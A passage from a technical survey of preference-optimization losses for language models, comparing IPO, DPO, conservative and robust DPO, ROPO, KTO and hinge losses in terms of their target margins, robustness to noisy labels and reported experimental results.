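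The errors cancel across the whole distribution because every pair can occur in either order. Let h = a(y) − a(y′), where a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Expanding the square shows that the target affects the choice of policy only through the average of h times the target. With the true win rates, the average of h · (w(y) − w(y′)) is the average of a(y)(2w(y) − 1). With the labels, an answer contributes +a(y) when it comes first and wins, and −a(y) when it comes second and loses. These contributions average a(y)(w(y) − (1 − w(y))), which is the same quantity. The argument requires the two answers to be independent draws from the same policy.

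Each recorded comparison then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the target margin is 1/β. With the loser first, the label is 0 and so is the target. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

Dropping the constant last term leaves (h − 1/(2β))² as the IPO loss for one pair. Its target, 1/(2β), is the midpoint between the two original targets, 0 and 1/β.

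At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the preferred answer by e⁵, or about 148. For two answers of 200 tokens each, this takes an average shift in log-probability of only 0.0125 per token. Under DPO's formula for the implied preference, a margin h at IPO's target gives the preferred answer a 62% chance of winning for any β, because βh = 1/2.

IPO has a bounded target but an unbounded loss. The slope of the loss keeps growing with distance from the target, whereas DPO's slope never exceeds β. A mislabeled pair that the model firmly ranks the other way can therefore produce a very large gradient in IPO training.

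The two losses are easiest to compare for a log-linear policy, where an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from normalization. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that IPO then becomes linear regression, with a closed-form solution. Lowering β moves the weights further in the same direction. DPO becomes logistic regression, which has no finite solution if some choice of weights ranks every pair correctly.

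### One pair with repeated labels

Several labels on the same pair show how each loss responds to disagreement. If a fraction p of the labels favor one answer, the average IPO loss is

p(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2β))²

The minimum is at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 0.1, the best margins are:

| Share of labels favoring the answer | IPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.1 |
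| 0.8 | 3 | 13.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46 |
| 1 | 5 | infinite |

Suppose the true preference is 0.8 but all three labels agree. IPO's target margin is then 5 instead of 3, which makes the odds too high by a factor of e², or about 7. DPO's target is infinite instead of 13.9. IPO's bound limits the error but does not separate real certainty from apparent certainty, since three unanimous labels give the same target as three hundred.

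IPO's best margin is also a linear function of p, so errors from small samples average out. With a single label and a true preference of 0.8, IPO's target is +5 in 80% of cases and −5 in the other 20%, which averages to the correct margin of 3. A model that treats similar prompts alike can benefit from this averaging. DPO's best margin with a single label is either plus or minus infinity, and these have no meaningful average.

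Comparing DPO and IPO at equal β overstates the effect of the bound, because part of the gap in the table comes from scale. Near p = 0.5, DPO's best margin rises four times as fast as IPO's at the same β, so IPO with β = 0.1 gives weak preferences about the same margins as DPO with β = 0.4. To match DPO at β = 0.1 on weak preferences, IPO would need β = 0.025. Its margins at p = 0.8, 0.99 and 1 would then be 12, 19.6 and 20. The first is close to DPO's 13.9, and the bound makes a large difference only for near-deterministic preferences.

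### Experiments with a few possible answers

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with a short list of possible answers and no prompt. They trained no language models.

The simplest case has two answers, one of which always beats the other, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 50%. The data come from the same policy. The better answer's win rate is 3/4, because half of its comparisons are against itself and each of those counts as half a win. The worse answer's win rate is 1/4. IPO's optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 100% for every β.

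The next experiment used three answers and one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The researchers trained a policy on these labels for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds. DPO ended up putting all the probability on A at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

This example also shows that IPO's target is not a ceiling. At β = 0.1 each pair has a target of 5, but if A leads B by 5 and B leads C by 5, then A must lead C by 10. In the best compromise, A leads B by 3.3, B leads C by 3.3, and A leads C by 6.7, which is above the target. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the same calculation gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

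The protection disappears when β is very small. Hu and colleagues adapted the three-answer test to use uncertain preferences, generated from a Bradley-Terry model in which the answers had relative strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.00001, IPO's target for each label was still finite, at 50,000, but both IPO and DPO put all the probability on the strongest answer.

A larger test by Azar and colleagues more closely reproduces the false certainty that sparse data can create. They drew 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 equally good answers, so each answer appeared twice on average. By chance, roughly 23% of the answers appear only as winners and another 23% only as losers. The correct policy is uniform, like the reference policy. At low β, both IPO and DPO moved far from it, and DPO pushed some probabilities down to about e⁻⁵⁷. As β increased, IPO returned to a nearly uniform policy while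 DPO stayed far from uniform. With 100 answers and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, but IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons.

The result supports the claim that β keeps its effect under IPO, but it is a one-sided test of which method learns better. The reference policy was already optimal, so any method that stayed closer to it would have scored better. At equal β, IPO also regularizes weak preferences four times as strongly.

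The last example has four answers and preferences that no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce. Each entry is the probability that the answer in the row beats the answer in the column:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

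The first three answers form a cycle, in which y₁ usually beats y₂, y₂ usually beats y₃, and y₃ usually beats y₁. The fourth, y₄, beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favored y₄ while DPO favored y₁, and they attribute the DPO result to y₁ beating y₂ almost every time.

IPO chooses y₄ because y₄ has the highest average win rate. DPO's reported choice does not follow from the table if every pair is equally common. The average log-odds are 0.82 for y₄ and 0.60 for y₁, so the objective with Ψ = logit also favors y₄. DPO's optimum can differ from that objective's when the Bradley-Terry model fails, but here it also ranks y₄ first. This is because, at the minimum of the DPO loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. Uneven sampling of the pairs or too few labels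 could produce the reported result, so the example is weak evidence that an unbounded Ψ leads DPO to choose a different answer.

### The match with reward capping

The functions Ψ correspond closely to the reward transforms used in RLHF:

| Ψ(p) | Reward in RLHF | Lower limit | Upper limit | Offline loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| logit(p) | Raw Bradley-Terry reward | none | none | DPO |
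| log p | Log-sigmoid | none | 0 | none from this derivation |
| p | PAR | 0 | 1 | IPO |

The match between PAR and IPO follows from their published formulas. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model is accurate, PAR's reward estimates an answer's average chance of beating the comparison answers. When the comparison answers come from π_data, this chance is the win rate w(y), which IPO uses as its reward. Fu and colleagues draw the comparison answers from the reference policy, so the two rewards agree if the reference policy also generated the dataset. PAR and IPO then have the same optimal policy at the same β.

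The log-sigmoid reward matches the general objective exactly only when there is a single comparison answer. Wang and colleagues compare each answer with one reference score per prompt, while the general objective averages log p over many comparison answers. IPO's derivation also does not extend to Ψ = log. It replaces p with a 0-or-1 label whose average is p, but the label's logarithm cannot replace log p in the same way because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

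In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) note a closely related equivalence, that RLHF with a calibrated reward has the same solution as IPO's objective. An answer's calibrated reward is the share of the reference policy's answers that it outscores. Each comparison counts as a full win, a tie or a loss, whereas PAR uses the probability of winning. Replacing the calibrated reward with its logarithm recovers best-of-n distillation, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling.

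The calibrated reward also allows a much tighter limit on the optimal policy than the general one for PAR. The calibrated reward is a rank, so its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, as long as no single answer is very likely. The average of exp(reward/β) is then close to β · exp(1/β), so the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1/β. At β = 0.005 this is a factor of 200, compared with a limit of exp(100) for PAR. The KL divergence is about 4.3 by Balashankar and colleagues' formula, compared with a general limit of 100 for PAR.

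PAR's limit is so loose because it must cover the case where the reference policy's answers are nearly all equally good, except for one extremely rare answer that beats them all. With ranks, some of the ordinary answers always score close to 1, nearly as high as the rare one. The tighter limit that ranks give also applies to IPO's optimum when the reference policy generated the data and preferences are deterministic and consistent, which is the same case in which DPO's margins diverge.

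Methods with the same optimum can still produce different results. Balashankar and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on the calibrated reward, using 100 reference answers per prompt, and compared it with IPO and other baselines. A larger PaLM 2 reward model judged the answers. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the calibrated reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the baselines, and on summarization it roughly matched the best of them. The researchers credit the calibration step, which depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, not on the size of its scores.

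Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain why the two approaches can diverge during training. Reinforcement learning with a win-rate reward evaluates the answers that the policy currently generates, while DPO, IPO and similar losses evaluate only the recorded pairs. An update can lower the loss by improving the ranking of a recorded pair, but also lower the win rate by moving probability toward poor answers that the dataset does not contain.

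Zhang and Ranganath also compared the logit, the logarithm and the identity directly, as rewards in PPO training. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and values of β from 0.001 to 1. A separate judge model relabeled the preference data and measured win rates against the starting model. These were the best results for each function with a Bradley-Terry reward model:

| Function | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant |
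| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit (raw reward) | 70% | 67% |
| Logarithm | 49% | 63% |
| Identity | 70% | 62% |

Other ways of estimating the preferences changed the ordering, and no function was consistently best. How well a run minimized its own loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of function did. Training on the raw reward did not collapse on HH-RLHF even at β = 0.001, unlike the PPO runs that failed without PAR. A bounded Ψ therefore has no general advantage when the unbounded version already trains successfully.

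### The choice of comparison answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum for Ψ = logit does not depend on π_data, because changing the comparison answers shifts every answer's score by the same amount. This is not true for a bounded Ψ. IPO's reward, for example, is a win rate against the comparison answers, so its optimum depends on π_data.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that no fixed sampling distribution can guarantee that IPO gives the highest probability to a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer more than half the time. Suppose C beats both A and B 55% of the time, and A beats B 95% of the time. If the three answers are equally common in the data and in the reference policy, A has an average win rate of 63% and C only 53%, so IPO favors A. IPO favors C only if B makes up less than one-ninth of the sampled answers.

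A suitable sampling distribution exists for any set of preferences, and Chen and colleagues' proof suggests one that favors the better answers. Choosing it requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

IPO's ranking is more stable when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that they follow a single order and grow stronger as the answers move further apart in it. Every Bradley-Terry model has this property. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then ranks the answers correctly under any sampling distribution, but the margins still depend on that distribution. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and −5, and β = 0.1. If nearly all the sampled answers resemble the third, the first two both win almost every comparison, and IPO's optimal margin between them is about 0.016. If the sample is split equally between the first two, the margin is 2.3.

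Reward capping also depends on its reference answers, but developers can choose those freely, whereas IPO's are fixed once the data have been collected. If the dataset is full of poor answers, all the good ones fall where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so favoring the best of them improves IPO's objective only slightly.

Shifting the sample toward higher-ranked answers has the opposite risk. Chen and colleagues prove that it widens the optimal margins and concentrates the policy on fewer answers when preferences are strongly transitive and meet a further condition. That condition holds, for instance, among a small group of clearly separated good answers when the many remaining answers are much worse. The effect can compound if developers repeatedly collect new data from the latest model and also update the reference policy. Under some settings the policy collapses onto a few answers, and when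 preferences form a cycle it can oscillate indefinitely. Less aggressive settings guarantee convergence, but a finite target for each pair does not by itself prevent collapse over several rounds. DPO behaves similarly in repeated training.

All these results, like IPO's derivation, assume that both answers in a pair come from the same distribution. Datasets that pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's, like those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, violate this assumption. The IPO loss can still train a model on such pairs with the same target, 1/(2β), but that target no longer follows from maximizing a win rate.

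## Smoothed labels and sigmoid-shaped losses

IPO gets a finite target by replacing the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. DPO can also have a finite target, while keeping the Bradley-Terry model, if its loss accounts for wrong labels. Eric Mitchell proposed such a loss, conservative DPO (cDPO), in a 2023 technical note on noisy preferences and DPO's relationship to IPO.

### Conservative DPO

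Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, where ε is below one half. cDPO gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

This is label smoothing, a common technique in classification that trains a model toward, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. The slope of the loss is β(σ(βh) − (1 − ε)), which is zero when the implied probability that the preferred answer wins equals 1 − ε. The target margin is therefore

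h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β

At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is 22, compared with 5 for IPO. A single smoothed label has the same effect as ten labels that split nine to one. The KL coefficient β also affects pairs with unanimous labels again, because doubling it halves the target.

Both targets are inversely proportional to β, so their ratio depends only on ε. They are equal when log((1 − ε)/ε) = 1/2, or ε ≈ 0.38. For any smaller ε, cDPO has the larger target.

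The losses differ more in how strongly they enforce the target. IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the margin's distance from the target. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that cDPO's gradient weight (the factor that multiplies β in a pair's gradient) is σ(−βh) − ε, which is DPO's weight minus a constant. With ε = 0.1, it ranges from 0.9 for a badly misranked pair to −0.1 for a pair far above its target. A wrong label can therefore produce almost as large a gradient as it does under DPO, while the gradient that reduces a margin above the target is small.

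The finite target comes from cDPO's approximation of the loss, not from the assumption that labels can be wrong. If labels flip with probability ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh), and the exact maximum-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. At ε = 0.1 this loss lies between 0.105 and 2.303, and its minimum is at an infinite margin, because 10% of labels can be wrong even when one response is certain to be preferred. Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO instead minimizes an upper bound on this loss.

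### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues object to cDPO because it is biased. Averaged over random flips, its loss does not equal the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their alternative, robust DPO (rDPO), reverses the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)]/(1 − 2ε)

When labels flip with probability ε, the rDPO loss averaged over flips includes the DPO loss for the correct label with a coefficient of ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The DPO loss for the reversed label cancels. With enough data, minimizing rDPO on noisy labels is therefore the same as minimizing DPO on clean ones.

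On a single pair, however, the loss has no lower limit. As h grows, the first term approaches zero and log σ(−βh) approaches −βh, so the loss falls roughly as −εβh/(1 − 2ε), whereas DPO's loss levels off at zero. The gradient weight under rDPO is σ(−βh) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never drops below 0.125 at ε = 0.1 or below 2 at ε = 0.4, while DPO's weight never exceeds 1. rDPO therefore has neither cDPO's bounded target nor the vanishing gradient weight that slows DPO as h grows.

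rDPO has a guarantee for policies that are log-linear in fixed features, provided the data cover those features well. It needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed limit, which keeps the margins finite, but the loss does not enforce that limit.

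Papers do not use the names of these two methods consistently. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), for example, prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. Because cDPO has a finite target and rDPO has no minimum on a single pair, a result reported for "rDPO" is hard to interpret without checking which formula the paper used.

### Tests with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a task with a known true score. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. The researchers built 10,000 training pairs from these scores, discarded near-ties, and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps, DPO trained on the clean labels had a mean score of 0.99. On the noisy labels, rDPO also reached 0.99, while DPO reached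 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

The two methods with bounded targets did worst, in cDPO's case possibly because it softens preferences that the noise has already softened. If the true preferences are certain and 40% of labels flip, similar pairs have the right label only 60% of the time. A model that treats those pairs alike already has a finite best margin under DPO, 4.1 at β = 0.1. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers the 60% to 52% and the best margin to 0.8. The test also rewarded positive sentiment without penalizing distance from the reference policy, which favors whichever method moves furthest in the right direction.

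Smoothing did help when the researchers used the same losses to fit a reward model and then ran PPO. The score rose from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction.

They also trained on HH-RLHF, whose true error rate is unknown. With Llama 2 7B, DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 46%, cDPO by 39% and rDPO by 51%. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for rDPO, then used the same value for cDPO.

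In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fitted a linear preference model to simulated comparisons with random flip rates of 10 to 40%. Compared with DPO, rDPO, which applies the unbiased correction, cut the relative error in the parameters from 0.63 to 0.41 but left the error in their direction unchanged at 0.38. In this simulation, the correction made the learned preferences stronger without making the model better at predicting which answer people prefer. Part of any difference between DPO and rDPO at a fixed β may therefore come from scale, as in comparisons of DPO with IPO.

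Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with β = 0.01. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Pythia-1B, but made the flips depend on the content of a pair, such as the length of its answers. They measured win rates against the model before preference training, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

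| Flipped labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 10% (Luo and colleagues) | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| Random, 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| Random, 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| Content-dependent, 10% (Xu and colleagues) | 60.1% | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| Content-dependent, 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% |
| Content-dependent, 30% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 57.9% |

The ranking reverses when some kinds of pairs have mostly wrong labels. Xu and colleagues created this situation by flipping every label to which a noise model gave a flip probability above 0.8. Random errors cancel across similar pairs, but these errors do not, so rDPO pushes the policy hard in the wrong direction. The smoothing in cDPO limits how far the policy can follow them, but this advantage is not robust. On a second dataset, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, cDPO beat rDPO at a 20% flip rate and lost at 10, 30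 and 40%. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the three methods finished within about two points of each other at a 40% flip rate.

### Losses shaped like a sigmoid

Another way to limit the harm from wrong labels is to reduce the influence of pairs that the model strongly disagrees with. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, do this by adding a sigmoid term to the DPO loss:

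L_sig = σ(−βh) = 1 − σ(βh)

The gradient weight of this term is σ(βh)σ(−βh), which peaks at 0.25 when h = 0 and falls toward zero as h moves away from 0 in either direction. When the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1%, the weight is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under DPO. A badly misranked pair therefore has almost no effect on the gradient, regardless of whether the label or the model is wrong.

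The sigmoid term is also symmetric, meaning that a pair's losses under the two opposite labels always add up to 1. If labels flip with probability η, the average loss is (1 − 2η)L_sig + η, which has the same minimizer as L_sig for any η below one half, so there is no need to estimate the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) places the ROPO loss in a wider family with this property.

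The drawback is that the best margin is infinite even when labels disagree. Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid term's optimum gives the favored answer a preference probability of exactly 1 whenever its true probability is above one half, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same optimum. DPO produces this false certainty only when the labels are unanimous.

The full ROPO loss keeps some of the DPO loss to soften this:

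L = 4α/(1 + α)² · (L_DPO + α · L_sig)

With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight on a badly misranked pair approaches 0.25 instead of zero. On pairs the model ranks firmly in the recorded order, ROPO's weight is about 3.7 times DPO's at the same margin. ROPO also removes the pairs with the highest losses during training and replaces some of them with newly sampled answers.

An ablation separates these parts. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

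| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| IPO | 88.5% | 87.3% | 82.9% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

ROPO's loss alone gained 3.7 points over DPO at a 40% flip rate, and filtering added another 1.7. IPO was no better than DPO at that rate in this test, but in a summarization test with Llama 2 7B, it fell by only 2.6 points between no added flips and 40%, while DPO fell by 21.6. ROPO did worse when flips depended on content. In Xu and colleagues' test of such flips with Llama 3.1 8B, it won 50% of comparisons at a 40% flip rate, while DPO won 56%. When most labels of a certain kind are wrong, a loss that pushes the model further toward the majority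 label also reinforces the error.

Xu and colleagues' own method uses the exact maximum-likelihood loss for flipped labels, but with a separate ε for each pair. A small model predicts ε from features such as length and the current margin. The gradient of this loss also fades at both extremes of the margin, and the loss has no finite target when ε is below one half. The method won 69% of comparisons in the same test, but the simulated flips came from the same type of model that predicted them.

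*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) compares losses by how much a few flipped pairs affect the trained parameters. As the model assigns the flipped label a lower probability, this influence approaches a nonzero constant under DPO, cDPO and rDPO, grows without limit under IPO, and approaches zero under Hölder-DPO, the loss the paper proposes. In its standard setting, Hölder-DPO's loss for one pair is −3p² + 2p³, where p = σ(βh), apart from a scaling factor. It runs from 0 when p = 0 to −1 when p = 1, so it is another bounded loss with an infinite target. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO won 63% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 58% for DPO and 57% for rDPO.

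The theory behind Hölder-DPO assumes that an accurate model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which implies that true preferences are nearly deterministic. If people prefer an answer 70% of the time, the other 30% of honest labels look like errors. When Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF, it estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. In many of the suspect pairs, both responses gave the information that a harmful request had asked for, so the labels may have been arbitrary rather than mistaken.

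Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), proposed by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, applies a sigmoid to single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable. Let u be an answer's log-ratio (its implicit reward divided by β), and let z₀ be an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The value of an answer is

λσ(β(u − z₀)) if it is desirable, and λσ(β(z₀ − u)) if it is undesirable

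The constant λ weights each class, and training maximizes the average value. This value resembles PAR's sigmoid reward in reinforcement learning, but uses the implicit reward instead of a reward model's score. Also, z₀ changes as the policy changes, whereas PAR compares against answers from a fixed model. The gradient again shrinks at both extremes, so an undesirable answer that the policy strongly favors has little effect on training. The value of a desirable answer keeps rising, more and more slowly, as its log-ratio grows, so the sigmoid sets no finite target.

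### Wrong labels and false certainty

The table shows how disagreement among repeated labels for one pair changes each loss's best margin. It uses β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 for cDPO and rDPO, and α = 14 for ROPO.

| Share of labels favoring the answer | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid term alone | ROPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 | infinite | 20 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | infinite | 38 |
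| 0.99 | 46 | 21 | infinite | infinite | 73 |
| 1 | infinite | 22 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

cDPO reduces every margin relative to DPO, while rDPO and the sigmoid-shaped losses increase them. These are opposite corrections for opposite problems. Random wrong labels make a strong preference look weaker than it is, so recovering the truth means strengthening what the labels show. A shortage of labels can make a weak preference look unanimous, and the remedy is to weaken it. cDPO and IPO therefore resist false certainty, and rDPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO resist wrong labels. KTO's sigmoid also belongs with the methods that resist wrong labels. None of these losses does both jobs well.

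One label per pair is not enough to tell which problem is present. Luo and colleagues derive the smallest possible error rate for detecting a flip from a single label, assuming that flipped and correct labels are equally common. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, even a test given this figure will be wrong in 20% of cases. Detecting every flip among 20,000 pairs would require people to prefer one answer in each pair roughly 99.995% of the time or more.

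Methods that weight each pair separately are still subject to this limit. Luo and colleagues' method reduces the weight of labels that the model contradicts and leaves the others at full weight. In their UltraFeedback test, it won 53 to 55% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, at every flip rate. But at most half of the pairs it flagged had flipped labels, and it won 53% even without added flips, so correcting those flips cannot fully explain the result. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well. It gave the reversed label an average weight of about 11%, spread evenly over flipped and correct pairs. cDPO at ε = 0.1 applies nearly the same average amount of smoothing, but it won only 44% at a 10% flip rate. Varying the smoothing with each pair's margin, as PLC-DPO does, probably matters more here than finding the wrong labels.

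Pairs that keep their full weight in Luo and colleagues' method still use the ordinary DPO loss, so their target is infinite if their labels are unanimous. Reweighting can also be combined with a bounded target. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it to weight the pair's loss, with reported gains for both IPO and DPO. Using it with IPO reduces the influence of doubtful labels while keeping the target finite for trusted ones.

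## Hinge losses and clipped log-ratios

A hinge loss is the most literal offline version of a reward ceiling, because it stops training on a pair once the pair's margin reaches a limit. The loss falls linearly as the margin grows and is zero beyond the limit, so pairs past the limit contribute no gradient.

### The hinge in SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarization models on human preferences with this loss:

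L = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first term reaches zero when the preferred answer is e^δ times as probable as the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to this term once that ratio reaches about 2.72. The second term, with weight λ, is ordinary supervised training on a good answer y_ref, which is either a human-written summary or the best of several samples from the model. This term keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory.

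The hinge term contains no reference policy. In terms of the log-ratio margin, its limit is

h = δ − log(π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))

Each pair therefore has its own limit, which depends on how probable the reference policy makes the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04, the limit is h = 1.69. If those probabilities are swapped, the limit is 0.31. A pair whose preferred answer starts out three times as probable as the rejected one has no hinge gradient.

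These limits vary much more for whole answers, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. A long preferred answer might start at a log-probability of −150 and a short rejected one at −100, which puts the limit at h = 51. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without stabilizing. They suspect this happened because other models had written the answers in the dataset. The missing reference policy may also have contributed, since long preferred answers keep their full gradient well after short ones have reached the limit.

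Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, measured the hinge relative to the reference policy instead:

L = max(0, 1 − βh)

Every pair now has the same limit, h = 1/β. Liu and colleagues describe this loss as the support vector machine counterpart of DPO, which is a form of logistic regression. They chose β, the coefficient in the loss, separately from the KL coefficient and set it to 0.05, so training on a pair stops at h = 20. At that point the odds of the preferred answer have grown by a factor of about 485 million, but for two answers of 200 tokens this requires an average change in log-probability of only 0.05 per token. They also dropped the supervised term because it made no significant difference.

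The newer loss often goes by the older name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the newer loss, which includes a reference policy, as SLiC-HF and shows how to select it in TRL, a software library for preference training. A result for "SLiC" can therefore refer to either loss, and only the newer one has the same limit for every pair.

### Losses that push, stop or pull back

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of two answers won. Any standard classification loss f then gives an offline preference loss f(βh). The table shows six of these losses, with their slopes at βh = 0.5 and βh = 2. The last two columns give the best value of βh when 80% or 100% of the labels on a pair agree.

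| Loss | f(z), where z = βh | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 2 | Best βh, 80% agree | Best βh, all agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | −0.38 | −0.12 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | −0.61 | −0.14 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | −0.18 | −0.03 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
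| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | −1 | +2 | 0.6 | 1 |

A negative slope means that training widens the margin. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep widening it indefinitely, though more and more weakly. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop at βh = 1, and the squared loss shrinks any larger margin back toward that value. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-answer test that Azar and colleagues had used for IPO. With the first three losses, the policy tended to put all its probability on the winning answer whatever the value of β, while the other three kept it closer to the reference policy.

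Tang and colleagues present all six as convex losses, but the Savage loss is not convex. It is the square of ROPO's sigmoid term and likewise has little gradient on badly misranked pairs. Unlike that term, it has a finite best margin when labels disagree, equal to DPO's.

Another weakness of the hinge is that when labels disagree, its best margin is βh = 1 whether 51% or 99% of them favor an answer. By DPO's formula, that margin always implies a 73% chance of winning, which is too high in the 51% case and too low in the 99% case. The truncated quadratic avoids this because its best margin is the same as the squared loss's as long as some labels disagree. A loss can therefore stop pushing the margin up past a limit and still reflect how strong a preference is.

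A hinge loss also limits the policy less than a reward ceiling does in RLHF. When an answer's reward reaches the ceiling, the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference. A hinge has no such pull, so training on other pairs can push a margin well past the limit. Suppose a dataset ranks four answers to one prompt and includes every pair of them. The hinge loss reaches zero only when each answer leads the next by at least 1/β, so the best must lead the worst by at least 3/β. The squared loss in the table is lowest when the best leads the worst by 1.5/β. With β = 0.1, those leads are 30 and 15. The difference disappears if each prompt has only one pair.

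A hinge loss does not protect against wrong labels. Its slope on a mislabeled pair stays at −1 until the model has learned the wrong label. As correctly labeled pairs reach the limit and stop contributing to the gradient, mislabeled pairs can make up a growing share of it.

Comparisons between these losses depend on how each paper defines β. Tang and colleagues put the squared loss's target at βh = 1, whereas the original IPO loss has its target at βh = 1/2. With the target at 1/2, the slopes in the table would be 0 and +3. "IPO with β = 0.1" can therefore mean a target margin of 10 in Tang and colleagues' version or 5 in the original. The two margins are equal if Tang and colleagues' β is twice the original's.

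Even with one convention, the same β regularizes some losses more than others. Near h = 0, any smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h²

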